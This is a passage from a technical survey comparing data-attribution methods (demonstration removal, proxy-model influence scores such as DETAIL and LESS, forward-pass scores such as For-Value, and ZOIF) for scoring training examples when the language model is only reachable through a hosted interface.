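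The method also needs the probability of one fixed response under every altered prompt. Unless the response is a single token, that requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the number of queries by learning one general rule that predicts the effects of deletions in new prompts. But the rule takes the model's attention weights as input, so it doesn't help the user of a closed model.

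Ranking a whole dataset by deletion is possible but gives only a rough result. Dividing 50,000 examples into 2,500 prompts of 20 and running 32 subsets of each prompt would take 80,000 queries. This would test each example as a demonstration for only one question, and only alongside others from the same prompt. Using 20 questions per prompt would take 1.6 million queries. The score measures how much an example helps as a demonstration, which may differ from how much it would help in training.

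### DETAIL and the transfer to GPT-3.5

A proxy model is an open model whose gradients or hidden states are used in place of the hosted model's. *DETAIL* uses a proxy to compute influence scores for the demonstrations in a prompt. Influence functions need weights that change with learning, but demonstrations don't change the model's weights. The study therefore relies on a theory that a transformer reading the prompt behaves as if it were fitting a small regression to the demonstrations.

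The proxy reads the prompt once. For each demonstration $i$, the method takes the hidden state $m_i$ at the last token before the label, from a layer in the middle of the network. It then fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the labels $y_i$ from the hidden states. With $\beta$ for the weights of this regression and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty, the influence of demonstration $i$ on a question $q$ is

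$$I(i,q) = n\,g_q^T\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i, \qquad g_i = m_i\,(m_i\cdot\beta - y_i) + \lambda\beta$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $K = \sum_i m_i m_i^T$. This is Koh and Liang's formula applied to the small regression, with the sign chosen so that a high score means a helpful demonstration. Setting $q = i$ gives the demonstration's self-influence, which is high for labels that don't fit the others.

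In the test that removed ten demonstrations, average accuracy was 58.0%, nine points higher than with random removal. Scoring took 5 to 10 seconds per prompt. Self-influence was also much better than single deletions at finding the wrong labels.

To test whether scores transfer between models, the study computed them on Vicuna-7B and used them to edit prompts for GPT-3.5, a hosted model from OpenAI. It removed ten of the 20 demonstrations, measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on 20 questions, and repeated this 20 times.

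| Task | Removed by Vicuna-7B's scores | Removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 51.5% | 44.7% |

The average gain is about 18 percentage points, twice the gain in the open-model test. The scores probably transfer so well because the study's standard set-up for this task gives wrong labels to five of the demonstrations, and those labels are wrong regardless of which model is used.

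A second experiment supports this explanation. *DETAIL* also used self-influence to reorder demonstrations without removing any. With three wrong labels in the prompt, reordering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points. With no wrong labels, it raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points but changed GPT-3.5's by −0.7 to +0.8 points. Vicuna-7B seems more sensitive to the order of good demonstrations, and scores that reflect one model's weakness are of little use for another.

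GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the published results for it are compared only with random choices. It would be useful to know whether a simpler score from the proxy, such as the loss on each label, transfers equally well.

### Selecting training data with a different model

LESS chooses fine-tuning data by comparing parameter gradients. To test whether one model's gradients can select training examples for another, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their pool with Llama-2-7B and trained two other models on it. The table compares the results with random selection and with data selected using the trained model's own gradients.

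| Model trained | Test | Random 5% | Selected with Llama-2-7B | Selected with the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The data selected with Llama-2-7B beat random data in all six cases, by 2.6 points on average. Data selected with the trained models' own gradients did slightly worse, beating random data by 2.1 points on average. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but these results show no sign that access to the target model's gradients helps. Xia and colleagues even found that a model with only 14 million weights, too small to do the tasks itself, could select useful data for larger models of the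 same family.

They explain that a selection should transfer when the dot products between different examples' gradients are roughly equal in the two models, and they take their results as support for this. But those results are benchmark scores, which are only indirect evidence. The selection could also transfer if the two models only agree on which examples have the same format as the target task. This simpler explanation is quite plausible, because Kim and colleagues found that gradients reflect answer format in eight models from four families.

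Transfer should be less reliable for scores that depend on what a particular model has learned. If a hosted model saw a rare fact many times in pre-training and the proxy never did, an example about that fact will be easy for the hosted model and hard for the proxy. Memorisation scores have the same problem, since two models trained on different data memorise different things. Architecture also matters. Kwok and colleagues found images whose difficulty depended on the type of network.

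Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that a smaller proxy's gradients may be misaligned with the target model's training, which would make the proxy's influence scores unreliable. If the hosted model returns log-probabilities, a user can check for obvious disagreement by comparing how the two models rank a few hundred examples by loss. A low correlation would be a good reason not to trust the proxy's gradients, while a high one would be encouraging but not conclusive, because two models can have similar losses and different gradients.

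### Scoring examples in a single forward pass

Backpropagation through a large language model takes a lot of memory, so several research groups have developed influence scores that use only forward passes. These methods still need access to the model's internals, because they use hidden states computed during the forward pass, which a hosted model normally doesn't return.

For-Value is a clear example. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, start with the gradient of the last layer, which turns the final hidden state into a logit for each possible token. Let $h_k$ be the final hidden state at position $k$ of the target text. Let $e_k$ be the prediction error there, a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, minus the model's probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights is then $-\sum_k e_k h_k^T$, and multiplying the gradients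 of two examples gives

$$\text{score}(z,z') = \sum_{k}\sum_{k'}(e_k\cdot e'_{k'})\,(h_k\cdot h'_{k'})$$

A training example gets a high score for another example if the model makes similar errors on the two and represents them similarly. The logistic model's only layer is its last, so the features take the place of the hidden state. For B = (0.5, 0) and D = (4.5, −2), the errors are both 0.38 and the dot product of the features is 2.25, so the score is 0.32. Multiplying the score by a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.032, the amount by which a training step on D lowers the loss on B.

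The algorithm runs the model once on each example, saves the hidden states and errors, and computes the scores from them. To save time, it ignores the probabilities of tokens that don't occur in the examples being compared.

Deng and colleagues report nearly perfect results at finding influential examples, but their test counts a training example as influential if it belongs to the same class as the test example. This measures how well the score groups similar examples, not whether training on them changes the model. The test on wrong labels is more informative for an auditor. When half the labels in a set of cat and dog photographs were flipped, For-Value had an AUROC of 0.885 on a model with 3 billion weights, compared with 0.770 for the best gradient-based method. On a model with 11 billion weights, For-Value had 0.995 and the best gradient-based method had 1.000.

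For-Value also worked well for choosing training data. Llama-3.1-8B solved 48.3% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on the 5% of examples that For-Value ranked highest, compared with 42.8% for the best gradient-based method and 47.8% for the full dataset. However, the scores used the test problems, so 48.3% is too optimistic for new problems. The medical experiment used separate examples for scoring, which avoids this problem. Of its 5,000 training examples, 40% had words inserted or removed at random. Training on the highest-ranked tenth gave an average accuracy of 62.4% over five medical tests, compared with 60.3% for the best gradient-based method and 59.8% before training. Scoring took 0.8 hours instead of 2 to 5.3.

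The last layer may not be reliable for this purpose. Yeh and colleagues found that influence scores from the first layer were much better at identifying the examples that had changed a model's predictions. Ran and colleagues defend the last layer by showing that its squared gradient is up to 27.8 times as large as the average for the layers inside the network, but they acknowledge that a large gradient isn't necessarily useful for comparing examples.

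The RISE method combines two scores computed from the last layer. One is essentially For-Value's product, which can rank a text too high because of shared words. For the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", it ranked a text about cat food and blanket orders above "Feline dozing on coverlet". The other score multiplies the errors by the last layer's weights, so that tokens with similar meanings count as similar, and it ranked the paraphrase higher.

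For-Value would work on a hosted model only if the provider returned the final hidden state for every token of the user's text and the probabilities of the relevant tokens. The RISE score for meaning also requires the last layer's weights.

### ZOIF: forward passes through altered weights

ZOIF also avoids backpropagation, but it requires more control over the model than For-Value because it changes the weights. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, estimate influence functions in three steps:

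1. Add small random changes to the weights and measure how the loss on a few target examples responds. This gives an estimate of the average parameter gradient, using the same zeroth-order method that estimates input gradients from queries.
2. Search for the change in weights $\Delta$ that corresponds to this gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, again using only losses.
3. For each candidate example $z$, compute the loss with the original weights $\theta$ and with the weights moved slightly along $\Delta$.

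Apart from a constant factor, the score in the last step is

$$-\frac{L(z,\theta+\alpha\Delta) - L(z,\theta)}{\alpha} \approx -\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot\Delta$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step. The lowest scores belong to the most helpful examples.

ZOIF saves memory but not time. For Llama-2-7B, the search in step 2 used at most 13 GB, compared with 34 GB with exact gradients. The whole procedure took about 44 hours, almost all of it in the last step, compared with 43 hours with exact gradients.

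To test the selection, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 10,000 examples chosen from a pool of 200,000. The best of four versions of ZOIF averaged 51.97 over three benchmarks, compared with 51.68 for LESS and 49.70 for random selection. Its lead over LESS is about as large as the variation between runs. The gain over random selection comes almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading test, where ZOIF scored 77.2 and random selection scored 69.5. On MMLU, training on the selected data gave a lower score than training on random data, and both scores were lower than the model's score before this training.

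More surprisingly, all four versions of ZOIF beat the corresponding versions with exact gradients, one of them by 3.9 points. If ZOIF works by approximating those gradients, it shouldn't consistently do better. Its estimates are also fairly noisy because it uses 30 random directions per target example. In the version that leaves out the Hessian, the estimated cosine between a target example's gradient and a candidate's would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. Averaging over many target examples reduces this noise, but something other than accurate influence estimates may explain part of the result.

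A provider would have to let users run the model with weights of their choice, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. A fine-tuning service could provide similar scores more simply. With plain gradient descent, a small training step on a target example lowers the loss on a candidate by about as much as a step on the candidate would lower the loss on the target. The user could therefore take one step on the target examples and measure every candidate's loss before and after. For 10,000 candidates, that takes one training step and 20,000 forward passes, instead of 10,000 separate training steps.

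The service would have to allow plain gradient descent, because the two effects generally differ with Adam. The scores would also leave out the Hessian, as TracIn does.

### Z0-Inf and saved checkpoints

Z0-Inf, a 2025 method by Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar, comes closer to black-box access. According to He and colleagues, it estimates influence from how losses on examples change across training checkpoints. If so, it doesn't need gradients or hidden states, but the provider must keep the checkpoints and let the user compute losses with each one. That might be possible for a user's own fine-tuning run, but not for a closed model's original training.

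Ran and colleagues use a different spelling, "ZO-Inf", for a method they list among those that store a gradient for each example. If they mean the same method, the two accounts conflict, and it is worth checking what the code computes before using it.

### Choosing between removal, a proxy and queries

For a language model behind an ordinary interface, the realistic options are removing demonstrations and using a proxy, because the user can't make the tiny changes to text that gradient estimates require. An auditor could also combine the two by ranking a large dataset with a proxy, then using examples from the top and bottom of the ranking as demonstrations for the hosted model to see whether they affect its answers differently. For an image classifier that returns probabilities, the user can also estimate the gradient directly from queries.

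| | Removing demonstrations | Scores from a proxy model | Gradient estimates from queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The effect of a demonstration on an answer, within one prompt | Gradients or influence in the proxy | The hosted model's own input gradient or loss curvature |
| Access to the hosted model | The probability of a chosen answer | None, though log-probabilities allow a check | Precise probabilities, and inputs that can change slightly |
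| Cost | 21 queries for single deletions from 20 demonstrations; 32 or more for random subsets | Gradients or hidden states from an open model; no queries | About 101 queries per example for a gradient norm |
| Main source of error | Redundant demonstrations, and effects of order | Differences between the two models | Noise, rounding and the choice of step size |
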